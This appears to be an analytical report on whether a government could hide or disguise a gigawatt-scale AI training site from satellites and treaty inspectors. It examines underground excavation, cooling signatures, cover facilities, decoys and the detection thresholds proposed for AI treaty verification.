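Hydropower engineers dig on this scale. At China's Baihetan dam, each of the two underground machine halls is 438 meters long, up to 34 meters wide and 89 meters high, with a volume of up to 1.3 million cubic meters. Chinese accounts put the dam's total underground excavation at about 25 million cubic meters. Its underground transformers handle 16 GW, so the electrical equipment for 1.3 GW could also go underground.

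Miller (2026), a data center journalist, calls going underground an expensive solution in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. That matters to a company competing on price, but at $1,000 per cubic meter, probably a high figure for large caverns in good rock, digging the middle design would cost $2 billion, or 5 percent of the reference site's $38 billion. Time is a bigger problem, because at 100,000 cubic meters a month the digging would take 20 months, longer than Abilene took to get from land clearing to its first computing. Crews could install equipment in finished halls while others kept digging, but the project would still probably finish later than one on the surface.

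A builder could avoid most of the digging by taking over an old mine. Large limestone mines have far more than 0.2 square kilometers of floor, though few lie near a gigawatt of spare power.

### Spoil, portals and traffic

Broken rock takes up about 1.5 times as much space as solid rock, so the 2 million cubic meters excavated for the middle design would make a heap 10 meters high covering 0.3 square kilometers, or about 3,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Moving it would take about 180,000 loads in 30-tonne trucks, or roughly 250 a day for two years.

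The builder could dump the excavated rock in a valley that a new reservoir will flood, crush it for concrete, or mix it with waste from a working mine. Portals, the openings where tunnels meet the surface, are smaller than the rock piles, but they need roads, and one must be large enough for transformers weighing a hundred tonnes or more. A shelter can hide what passes through a portal, but the shelter itself is visible. Commercial images in FAS's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* clearly show the shelters over the suspected silos, but what lies under them remains uncertain.

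A cheaper method is to dig a pit, build the halls in it and cover them with earth. However, satellites could see the full layout until the roof went on, as they could at an ordinary site.

### Why rock cannot absorb the heat

Trade publications often list cool ground as an advantage of underground data centers. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* says cool ground can improve cooling efficiency and reduce energy use. The ground protects a site from heat waves and can absorb a useful share of the heat from a small load, but a gigawatt is far more than it can absorb.

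In a year, heat from the halls would warm only about 5.6 meters of the surrounding rock. The distance heat travels through rock is roughly the square root of the rock's thermal diffusivity multiplied by time. Typical rock has a diffusivity of about one millionth of a square meter per second, and a year has 31.5 million seconds, which gives √31.5, or 5.6 meters.

If the middle design consisted of 10 kilometers of tunnel, 20 meters wide and 10 meters high, its floors, walls and ceilings would have an area of 0.6 square kilometers. If the builder kept those surfaces 30 degrees Celsius warmer than the surrounding rock, the rock would absorb an average of about 18 watts per square meter in the first year, or 11 MW in total. That is less than 1 percent of the site's heat, and by the end of the year the rate would have dropped to half the average.

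Pipes in boreholes would carry the heat into more of the rock. Ground heat exchangers typically transfer about 50 watts per meter of borehole, so 1.3 GW would need about 26,000 kilometers of boreholes. A full year's heat would warm about 0.6 cubic kilometers of rock by 30 degrees.

Underground water absorbs heat better, but it also warms up. Iron Mountain's data center, 67 meters down in a Pennsylvania mine, uses a 35-acre aquifer for cooling, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly why not bury them all*. Even if that water were 10 meters deep, the reference site would warm it by 10 degrees in about 13 hours.

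### Bringing the heat to the surface

The heat must therefore leave through air or water. The table shows how large the openings must be to carry the flows calculated earlier for a 10-degree rise. The sizes are based on air moving through shafts at 15 meters a second and water moving through pipes at 3 meters a second.

| Route | Flow | What reaches the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Air blown through the halls | 108,000 m³ of air a second | about 290 shafts, each 8 m wide |
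| Water piped to dry coolers | 31 m³ of water a second | two pipes 3.6 m wide, and 21,600 m² of fan openings |
| Water piped to evaporative towers | 31 m³ of water a second | the same two pipes, and about 43 towers |
| River or sea water | 31 m³ of water a second | an intake and an outlet, each 3.6 m wide |

The first route would be self-defeating, because mountainsides with 290 large shafts would be more conspicuous than an ordinary data center. The second and third bury the computers but leave the cooling equipment in the open, where analysts can count it.

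However, the cooling equipment need not be near the computers. Pumping the water through pipes to coolers 10 kilometers away and back would take only about 10 MW of power. A rival that found the coolers would see a gigawatt of heat with no obvious source and have to trace the pipes to find the computers. The coolers could also stand beside a power station, where large amounts of waste heat are normal.

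River or sea cooling leaves the fewest traces. The intake and outlet can both be under water, so the main signatures would be the warm water and the power supply. But the site would need strong rock, a large body of water and a gigawatt of power, and far fewer places have all three than are suitable for a warehouse.

Smaller sites are easier to bury. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which they estimate would need about 6 MW. Air cooling for 6 MW takes about 500 cubic meters a second, which one 8-meter exhaust shaft could handle at a moderate air speed. Matching a reference site with a million H100-equivalents would take about 200 such clusters. They would have to train together over long-distance links, which would slow training somewhat. Every extra site would also add staff, guards and another chance of discovery.

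### Underground data centers today

Underground data centers exist, mostly in disused parts of mines. Besides Iron Mountain's, Bluebird Network runs one 26 meters down in Missouri limestone that also has chilled-water systems, according to Fierce Network. Most underground data centers draw between a few megawatts and a few tens of megawatts, which is small by AI standards.

The Lefdal data center, in a former mine on the Norwegian coast, has advertised room for about 200 MW and uses cold fjord water for cooling. Tencent built data halls in tunnels through a hill in Guizhou and has said the site can hold 300,000 servers, which would draw about 90 MW at 300 watts each. Neither site has ever been secret. No operator is known to run anything close to a gigawatt of computing underground, so the best precedents for removing that much heat from inside a mountain are nuclear facilities.

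### Zheleznogorsk

In 1950 the Soviet Union began building a plutonium plant 250 to 300 meters underground beside the Yenisei River in Siberia. A closed town, Krasnoyarsk-26 (now Zheleznogorsk), served the plant. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 27,000 prisoners worked on the project and that crews removed several million cubic meters of rock. The reference site would require removing about as much. The first of the plant's three reactors started in 1958.

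Soviet reactors of this type each gave off well over a gigawatt of heat, so the mountain shed more heat than the reference site would. The Yenisei River carried it away. The plant's fans moved about a million cubic meters of air an hour, which could remove only about 3 MW at a 10-degree rise. The river's flow there averages roughly 3,000 cubic meters a second, so 1.3 GW of heat would warm the whole river by about 0.1 degrees once it had mixed. A thermal satellite could miss a change that small, though it might detect the warmer water near the outlet.

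Putting the plant underground did not hide its existence. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, describes a CIA report from a source who had been at the site in 1957, before the first reactor started. The source said that the installations were entirely underground, that eight watchtowers guarded the perimeter, and that great heat rose from the elevator shaft. The heat must have come from machinery or steam pipes, since no reactor was running. Guards were ordered not to speculate about the plant's purpose, but some people there were convinced it was an atomic installation.

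By 1970 American analysts were mapping the surface works from photographs. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) describes a strip of housing and industry about 16 kilometers long, with a concrete plant and the remains of a labor camp. The analysts traced steam pipes from heating plants to the tunnel entrances and two 35-kilovolt power lines to the underground area. Two lines of that size could carry perhaps 40 MW, about 3 percent of what the reference site would need.

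The same analysts could see the railcars and storage yards of a walled factory on the surface but could not tell what it was making. They knew the buried plant's purpose better, probably because defectors and other evidence had already identified that complex as nuclear.

A data center would not produce some of that other evidence. Separating plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that spreads through the atmosphere, and American analysts used it to estimate Soviet plutonium production. JPRS (1992), an American government service that republished foreign news, carried a Russian news item saying that the underground reactors had also polluted the Yenisei with radioactive cooling water. Warm water from a data center would contain nothing to show what had heated it.

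### Project 816 and Fordow

China began a similar plant, Project 816, in the late 1960s, inside a mountain near Fuling in what is now Chongqing. Around 60,000 people worked on it and dug out about 1.5 million cubic meters of rock. China stopped the work in 1984, before the plant had made any plutonium, declassified it in 2002 and later opened it to tourists. The Chinese public did not know about the project for more than thirty years, but that is weak evidence about what foreign governments knew. The plant never ran, so its builders never had to hide its heat.

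Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, is closer to a modern test. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western governments knew. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. There was a similar delay at Al-Kibar between finding the site and identifying its purpose.

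Fordow's main hall has room for about 3,000 centrifuges. If each used 500 watts, as assumed earlier for Natanz, they would use 1.5 MW in total, nearly 900 times less than the reference site. Although Fordow was buried and needed so little power, it became known before it was finished.

### Ground movement, tremors and gravity

Analysts have three main ways to look for the cavity itself.

Radar satellites can measure ground movement by comparing images from repeated passes, down to a few millimeters with enough images. If the ground above the middle design settled by 0.5 percent of the excavated volume, spread over a square kilometer, it would sink by about 1 centimeter, which is detectable. Deep caverns in hard rock might cause a fifth of that or less, and landslides or groundwater could easily mask the movement. Radar is more likely to detect the growing spoil heap than the sinking ground.

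Seismic sensors outside the country would mostly miss the blasting used to dig an underground site. A tunnel blast uses up to a few tonnes of explosive, usually in a series of smaller charges, and registers at about magnitude 2 or below. Nearby sensors would detect it, but ordinary mines and quarries set off similar blasts every day. Tunnel-boring machines avoid blasting altogether. Once the site was running, its pumps and transformers would vibrate steadily, but only sensors planted within a few kilometers might detect this.

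Excavating 2 million cubic meters of rock would remove about 5.4 million tonnes and slightly weaken gravity above the site. If the halls were 250 meters down and spread over a block 600 meters square, gravity directly above would fall by about one part in four million. A good instrument on the ground could measure that, but a surveyor would have to carry it across the guarded mountain above the halls. Satellites that map gravity detect only changes of about a billion tonnes or more, spread over hundreds of kilometers, so the excavation would be nearly 200 times too small for them to detect.

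These figures come from general physics. Governments publish little about how well their sensors find tunnels, and a classified method may do better. In the cases whose history is public, analysts learned mostly from people, portals and surface works. Finding a tunnel is also weak evidence of a hidden AI project, because American defense officials estimated in the early 2000s that there were about 10,000 hardened or deeply buried military sites worldwide.

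Public analysts can be decades late in documenting an underground site. FAS's *Elusive Chinese Submarine Cave* describes the first public satellite images of a Chinese underground submarine base that had existed for nearly thirty years and had long been rumored.

### Beijing Military City

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that a huge construction site southwest of Beijing could hide an AI campus. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) His argument depends on three claims with very different levels of support: that China is building something very large there, that the site is a wartime command center with bunkers, and that it might also contain an AI data center.

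Al Jazeera (2026) compared satellite images from January 2023 and May 2026 and found that large concrete buildings had replaced villages and farmland. Images from January to April 2026 showed crews roofing some of the central blocks, and fewer cranes by April. Al Jazeera puts the site at 7.4 square kilometers, somewhat more than the 1,500 acres (6.1 square kilometers) that the Financial Times reported in early 2025.

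The second claim comes mainly from American officials interviewed by the Financial Times and from analysts who studied its images. Renny Babiarz, a former American government imagery analyst, saw signs of "several possible underground facilities" linked by possible passageways but said a fuller assessment needed more data, according to Taiwan News. It also reported that no military presence had been spotted there. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that a former intelligence official thought the site's size and "partially buried characteristics" suggested it would replace the command center in the Western Hills outside Beijing. The Financial Times's reporters also found guards and signs banning photography.

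China has not confirmed any of this, and a researcher in Taipei, Hsu Yen-chi, told the Financial Times that the site might be an administrative or training complex, according to NextWaveWire (2026). It is plausible that the site is a command center, but that is an interpretation based on excavation, cranes and guards.

The third claim is conjecture. Webster argues that the site is large enough, that a military purpose would explain the heavy security, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He acknowledges that his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that China would hide any evidence if it had such a program, but that reasoning would apply to any guarded construction site in China.

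Some of his supporting points are also weak. He compares the 1,500 acres near Beijing with about 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres (about 4 million square feet) is the floor area Meta announced for its buildings, and the whole site is about 2,250 acres. A lake typically sheds about 40 watts per square meter for each degree it is warmed, so shedding 1.3 GW with a 10-degree rise would take more than 3 square kilometers of water. A warm lake of that size would be one of the clearest thermal targets near Beijing. The reference site would also use roughly 5 to 7 percent as much electricity each year as the city does, and it would need new high-voltage lines that satellites could see.

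A command center will have computers, so a cluster of about ten megawatts could sit inside this one without attracting attention. A gigawatt campus here is much less likely. This is one of the construction sites that foreign analysts watch most closely, so a government that wanted to hide its chips would do better to choose a place nobody was photographing.

### Protection from attack

The best reason to bury a data center may be to protect it. Analysts see the bunkers near Beijing as shelter from American bunker-buster weapons, according to Asia Times, and no one suggests they are meant to keep the site secret. China's older command center is an even clearer case, since Pike (2000) had published the coordinates of the mountain above it in *Yuquan Shan Mountain* by June 2000. Miller reports that drone strikes on several Amazon facilities in 2026 renewed interest in underground data centers,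 whose operators advertise their bunkers.

Building underground also gives only limited protection against attack. In June 2025 American bombers attacked Fordow with the largest conventional bunker-busters they had, and the American military said the bombs had gone down ventilation shafts. Iran had tried to cover the shafts with concrete a few days earlier, but analysts had studied the mountain for 15 years, which helped the attackers target them.

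An attacker could shut down a buried data center within minutes, without reaching the chips, by destroying its transformers, coolers or water intake. But the servers and networking equipment, worth about $26 billion at the reference site, would probably survive, along with any model stored there. Replacing coolers might take months, and replacing hundreds of thousands of chips could take much longer. A government that mainly feared attack could therefore gain a lot from burial even if every rival knew where the site was.

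## Disguise and decoys

A government that cannot hide a gigawatt site could still mislead a rival about it. It could disguise the purpose of the buildings while leaving them in plain view. It could also build false sites as decoys, giving the rival more places to check. Disguise can be cheap because a suitable cover may already exist, but decoys are expensive because a convincing one has to look right to every sensor the rival uses.

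Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider disguised industrial sites a likelier way to evade an AI treaty than data centers on the seabed. They found that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. In a disguised factory, they could walk to the rack. The paper examines seabed sites in detail and disguised ones only by comparison.

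### A steelworks or smelter

One forum commenter suggested that China could hide an AI data center inside a factory that already draws power to make steel. An existing factory has a grid connection, fences, large buildings and heavy traffic, so the builder could avoid much of the visible construction.

A steelworks would be a poor disguise because few draw a gigawatt of electricity. Works that make steel from ore also generate much of their electricity from furnace gases, so shutting down the furnaces would reduce the power supply too. At works that melt scrap, the load rises and falls sharply with each batch.

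An aluminum smelter's power use closely matches that of a gigawatt-scale data center, since a smelter that makes 0.8 million tonnes a year draws 1.3 GW day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills and chemical plants among the industries whose flat, continuous load resembles a data center's. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring power grids to find undeclared sites, but the simplest form of monitoring would miss a converted smelter, because its load would hardly change.

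A rival with very detailed grid measurements might still notice a difference, because chips work in step during training and a large site's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. Operators can smooth these swings with batteries or by giving waiting chips dummy work.

Cooling equipment is harder to explain at a smelter. A smelter releases its heat through roof vents along its long halls, so it does not need 43 cooling towers or fan openings covering three soccer fields. Many Chinese smelters have their own coal power stations, where extra cooling towers would look less odd.

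The smelter would also stop making aluminum. At about $2,500 a tonne, the lost 0.8 million tonnes a year would be worth $2 billion, which a government spending $38 billion could afford. Hiding the loss would be harder, because some 60 railcars of alumina would no longer arrive each day, and the smelter's suppliers and customers would know that the trade had stopped. The government could keep part of the smelter running, but that would leave less power for the computers.

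Disguising the project as an aluminum smelter would suit China far better than the United States. China makes more than 40 million tonnes of aluminum a year, so one large smelter accounts for about 2 percent of its output. All American smelters combined have recently made less than 0.8 million tonnes a year, so the United States has no single smelter with enough power.

### A cryptocurrency mine

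A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers that earn digital money by solving puzzles. It resembles an AI data center more closely than a smelter does. Like a data center, it turns nearly all its electricity into heat, employs few people and ships no product. Some AI campuses, including Abilene, were first planned as mines.

The reference site's size would make it hard to disguise as a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW. The largest has up to 500 MW, less than half of the 1.3 GW the reference site needs, so a mine that size would attract attention just for being the biggest. In China, which banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, a mine of any size would need explaining.

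Mining machines also work independently, so they need no fast network between them, and they often sit in cheap, air-cooled sheds. Many American mines shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive. An operator with $26 billion of AI servers would be reluctant to do that, so a supposed mine that ran through every price spike would look suspicious.

Missing output could also expose a site disguised as a bitcoin mine. Bitcoin miners make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and whoever solves it first adds a block to a public ledger and collects new bitcoins. A gigawatt of modern machines would have supplied about 6 percent of the network's guessing power in 2025 and earned roughly 26 bitcoins a day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that anyone can check such output quickly and with near-certainty. But the ledger doesn't record where the work was done. Most miners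 combine their efforts in pools, and a government could credit the disguised site with blocks from a mine elsewhere. Inspectors would have to visit the site to find out whether it was mining.

Governments already suspect cryptocurrency mines of hiding other activities. In 2024, American officials shut down a Chinese-owned mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared surveillance, according to Lawfare.

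### A commercial cloud campus

The best way to disguise a national AI project is to put it inside a commercial AI data center. If a state rented or took over part of a campus, the power, cooling, permits and chips would all be what a rival expected to see. The state would only have to hide who was using the site and for what.

Outsiders usually learn who uses a data center only when the owner or user discloses it or someone leaks it. Epoch AI often cannot identify the user, and Applied Digital's customer at Boyce stayed unnamed even after the site was public. A private company can hide the user with ordinary contracts, and a government could also use secrecy laws.

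American intelligence agencies have used classified cloud services from Amazon for more than a decade. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for the American government, about the size of the reference site. Some of that capacity is for secret and top-secret work. Amazon disclosed the customer and the scale, but the agencies can still keep secret what they compute there.

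A shared campus has weaknesses too. Lawfare warns that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centers, where a spy could walk in and plant a device. A secret project would need whole buildings to itself, so existing tenants might have to be removed, which could be a clue. The owner's engineers and accountants would also know that one customer was using an enormous amount of capacity.

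Network traffic would reveal little, because a training site exchanges very little data with the outside world. A training set of 15 trillion words or word fragments, at 4 bytes each, is 60 terabytes, which one 100-gigabit link could carry in about 80 minutes. A campus that served millions of users would have much more traffic, but low traffic would not make a secret site stand out, because many commercial buildings are also used only for training.

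| | Aluminum smelter | Cryptocurrency mine | Cloud campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Close match | Steady, but far larger than any known American mine | Match |
| Cooling equipment | Needs fans or towers that a smelter lacks | Similar | Match |
| Missing output | 0.8 million tonnes of metal a year | About 26 bitcoins a day | Some capacity that other customers could have used |
| Network links | Little traffic, as expected | Little traffic, as expected | Match for a training site |
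| Who could expose it | Suppliers, customers, rail workers | Inspectors, staff | Staff, auditors, other tenants |

The best disguise depends on why the government wants secrecy. The cloud campus is the strongest cover for hiding a military project from a competitor. It would work less well under a treaty that required countries to declare their data centers, because inspectors would already be visiting the campus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking declared data centers for hidden rooms with extra computers. A gigawatt of hidden computers would also create a large gap between the site's total power use and what its declared computers needed. A smelter might escape these inspections because nobody would have listed it as a data center.

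### The MX shell game

An American plan to protect nuclear missiles shows how decoys can work. In the late 1970s, the Air Force proposed keeping 200 MX missiles in 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Crews would have moved them at random among shelters about a mile apart, according to DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*. Soviet planners would have had to attack all 4,600 shelters unless they knew which ones held missiles, in which case they could have attacked the whole force with 200 warheads.

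The plan therefore required the empty shelters to be indistinguishable from the full ones. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for the US Congress, explains how difficult this would be and lists ten kinds of physical signature, including heat, sound, radar echoes, magnetic fields, chemical vapors, and the slight tilt of the ground under a heavy load. The Air Force could try to remove a signature through design, shield it, mask it with noise, or reproduce it in the decoys. It planned to put a dummy as heavy as a missile in every empty shelter. Because each missile's support equipment used 10 to 20 kilowatts, the empty shelters might also have needed equipment that drew the same power.

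Crews could also have given the secret away, so they would have had to do the same things with the same equipment for the same length of time at every shelter, whether or not they were delivering a missile. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a single signature the Air Force had failed to match could endanger the whole missile force, and that the United States might never find out that the Soviets had discovered one. President Reagan canceled the shelter plan in October 1981, before the Air Force had tested the decoys at full scale.

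The same reasoning applies to data centers, but a decoy would need far more power. The 4,400 empty MX shelters would have needed only 44 to 88 MW of dummy power in total. A single decoy of the reference site would need 1.3 GW to match it at full load, about 15 to 30 times as much.

### Military dummies and India's nuclear tests

Decoys have often worked in war, usually against an enemy with few sensors and little time. During the Second World War, Britain lit fires in open country at night so that German crews would mistake them for burning cities and bomb the wrong place. The crews had little information besides the light of the fires. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told reporters that Russia had fired cruise missiles at wooden copies of Ukraine's American rocket launchers. The copies only had to fool a drone operator for a few minutes, and each cost far less than the missile that destroyed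 it. A data center decoy would have to fool a rival for years and would cost far more than any missile.

India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests show what a government can hide from satellites at a site its rival already knows about. In late 1995, American analysts saw signs in satellite images that India was preparing a test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, says the American ambassador showed Indian officials some of the images when he asked them to stop. India suspended the work, but the images had shown its officials what the analysts were looking for.

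According to Clark, India used that knowledge in 1998. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. They hid the test shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists traveled under false names in small groups and wore military uniforms at the site so that they would look in images like the soldiers who normally maintained the site. They used code words on the radio, calling one shaft "White House." Only a few people knew of the plan, and Indian diplomats assured the Americans that there would be no surprise test.

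India's 11 May test also seems to have fallen in the middle of a gap in satellite coverage. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) calculated the satellite passes and found that an American radar satellite did not get a view of the site until two and a half hours later. The calculation cannot show whether India chose the time to exploit the gap.

Clark says India also created a diversion. It prepared to test a minor air-defense missile on its east coast but added equipment to make the work look like preparations for a longer-range missile that interested the Americans more. This is the only part of the Indian plan that resembles a decoy, but the evidence for it is weaker than for any other part. Clark relies on an Indian newspaper and other press reports, and David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA (1998), said he wouldn't give the story much credence.

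India's deception was only part of the reason the United States missed the tests. When asked whether they were an American intelligence failure or an Indian success in keeping a secret, Jeremiah answered "about equal." Only one analyst regularly worked on the problem. When Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on it for five days afterward, they could piece together signs that something had been going on. The National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, says satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analyzed them in time. Analysts also expected the new government to hold back from testing. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes a CIA paper from April 1998 that suggested a change in India's nuclear policy was not imminent.

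The builder of a gigawatt site could use some of India's methods. It could move chips and transformers at night or under cover, and learn from Epoch AI's published methods which features analysts look for. But the cooling equipment would have to stay outside and run around the clock, and the builder would need to hide the site for years rather than weeks. There are also many more satellites now, so the gaps between passes are shorter. The Americans had shown India what they looked for, whereas a builder today would know the public methods but not an intelligence service's secret ones.

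### The price of a convincing decoy

A decoy's cost depends on which checks it has to pass. The cheapest is an empty shell. At roughly the price of a plain warehouse, $1,000 to $1,500 per square meter, buildings as large as the reference site's would cost $450 million to $650 million. Dummy cooling units and a fake substation might bring the total to about $1 billion. A thermal image would expose the shell as soon as the site was supposed to be running, because its cooling units would be cold.

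A decoy could fool a thermal camera with little power, because the camera doesn't detect most of a real site's heat. Keeping 0.2 square kilometers of dummy equipment 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings would take perhaps 30 to 50 MW in a light wind, or about 3 percent of the reference site's power. Motors could turn the decoy's fans for a little more power.

To pass a check of its power supply as well, the decoy would have to draw roughly as much power as the real site. Large resistors could cheaply turn the electricity into heat, but the decoy would still need real transformers, power lines and cooling equipment. Its land, buildings and utility works could therefore cost as much as the real site's $12 billion. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity would typically cost another $400 million to $550 million a year.

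| Decoy | Cost | Power | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | about $1 billion | a few MW | Thermal images, motionless fans |
| Heated shell | a little over $1 billion | 30 to 50 MW | Utility records, lightly loaded power lines |
| Full-load shell | up to $12 billion, plus about $0.5 billion a year | 0.8 to 1.0 GW on average | Missing chip deliveries, workers |

Even the full-load shell would have no chips, so a rival tracking chip shipments would notice that none had gone there, unless the government also delivered thousands of rack-sized crates. Building each decoy would also take thousands of construction workers, any of whom could reveal that the halls contained only heaters.

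### How many decoys would matter

Few real sites are the size of Colossus 2 or New Carlisle, so a handful of decoys would noticeably enlarge the list of candidates. If one real site stood among nine perfect decoys, a rival that could investigate only one site would have a 10 percent chance of choosing correctly. A rival that investigated two sites a year would eventually find the real one, but it would take three years on average. That is longer than the 29 months it should take to build Abilene, and long enough to finish several training runs.

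Nine full-load decoys would cost up to $108 billion, nearly three times as much as the real site. They would need 11.7 GW of grid connections and at least 45 large transformers, which already have long delivery times. If they generated their own power, they would need about 27 of the largest gas turbines. GE Vernova planned to produce about 20 GW of gas turbines a year by late 2026, so the decoys would take more than half of a year's output at that rate. Matching the MX plan's ratio of 22 empty shelters for each missile would cost up to $264 billion and require 28.6 GW of power.

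Decoys would use up different scarce resources in different countries. American AI companies already struggle to get enough power, so every gigawatt used by a decoy could have run a real data center. China has fewer advanced chips, but it added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly wind and solar. It could therefore spare the electricity more easily, and it would not have to import the transformers.

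Decoys offer little protection against an attack. A rival willing to strike one data center could strike ten, and the extra missiles would cost far less than the extra buildings. Decoys could also backfire on a government that wanted to avoid a race, because a rival that saw ten apparent gigawatt sites might assume all of them were real and build more of its own.

Companies are already building large data centers that could serve as decoys at no cost to the government. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide as of 2023, and the number has grown since. These sites draw power, receive chips and employ technicians, so from the outside they look the same as a secret project. If a government hid its work inside one of them, a rival would have to learn who was using the computers at each candidate site to rule it out.

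## Estimates that combine the evidence

Nobody has published a probability that a rival would find a gigawatt AI site. The researchers who have tried to weigh the detection methods together were mostly designing AI treaties. They asked how small a site must be to escape notice, or how many chips a country could divert without getting caught. The reference site is much larger than any site they think could easily stay hidden, but they have little evidence about builders who try to conceal their sites.

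### How small a hidden site has to be

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden computing capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as sites get smaller. Inspectors can monitor a chip as easily at a small site as at a large one, but a small data center is hard to tell from the buildings around it.

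One estimate is that AI data centers nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW. Below that size, their cooling equipment starts to look ordinary.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building this small |
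| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings have central chillers, but those buildings hold 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a builder actively concealing a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The reference site has 0.8 to 1.2 million, about ten times the top of that range.

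The two researchers say the 10,000 figure rests on Joshua Clymer's test alone. The 100,000 figure has even less evidence behind it, because nobody has run a public test on sites whose builders were hiding them. It is the size at which the researchers become fairly confident of detection, so it is weak evidence that a site of 90,000 would stay hidden or that one of 200,000 would be found.

Both thresholds will also change as chips improve, because satellites detect cooling equipment, not computing capacity. 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents with the chips Google is likely to install by 2028, but it supports only about 4,800 with Huawei's chips at Horinger. For a satellite search, 10 MW is the more durable figure.

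Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can use satellites on its own, but it needs access to the other country's airspace to use aircraft and the cooperation of utilities to monitor electricity records. Without a treaty, a rival would have to break into the utility's network or recruit someone there to get those records.

### One large site or a hundred small ones

A government could respond to the thresholds by splitting the project into smaller sites. Matching the reference site would take about 100 sites of 10 MW or ten of 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023. A hundred more would have raised that total by 8 to 30 percent, which is a lot for one country to add unnoticed. There were perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, so a thousand sites of 1 MW would blend in better. But the government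 would have to connect, staff and guard all of them.

A single small site might be enough to break a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 1 trillion trillion to 1,000 trillion trillion operations. The table gives the time each site would need at its chips' theoretical top speed, though real runs would take longer.

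| Training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion trillion operations (the limit in one proposal) | 6 days | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 500 trillion trillion (Grok 4) | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 trillion trillion (the limit in two proposals) | 19 months | 58 days | 6 days |

A site near the limit of what satellites can detect could therefore break a strict agreement within weeks, but it could not compete with a rival that runs gigawatt campuses openly. Competing would require small sites to train models together, with slower links and extra staff.

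Splitting a program across many sites hides the location of most sites better than it hides the program's existence. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival had an independent 5 percent chance of discovering each of 100 sites. It would have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding none, so it would almost certainly learn that the program existed, but on average it would find just five sites. Analysts might then use similarities among those five to recognize the others, or trace a supplier that served them all.

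Splitting the project among many data centers doesn't reduce the number of chips the government has to buy. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. They also expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centers act as one, and they note that chips are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate. They would still watch data centers, including fairly small ones, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

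### The covert project in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, estimates how many chips a country could keep out of such a system. The group writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI. In this one, which it calls "Plan A," the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and so delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. Since a secret project could wreck the agreement, the researchers also modeled one:

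1. **The world's supply.** The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029.
2. **Diversion.** China starts setting chips aside a year before the agreement begins. The group estimates that a competent effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent confidence interval. On the scenario's supply it comes to 0.2 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the group's median was about 1.5 million.
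3. **The project.** The branch of the scenario with a secret project gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the supply.
4. **Progress.** About half of the world's chips, some 100 million H100-equivalents, work on AI research. The secret project has one two-hundredth as many. The researchers treat computing capacity as a main driver of progress, so the project moves slowly.

The model also assumes that new algorithms will leak to the secret project but that chips will not. The plan therefore restricts research into more efficient algorithms and lets the open projects grow mainly by adding chips, which makes a secret project's stock of chips steadily less useful in comparison.

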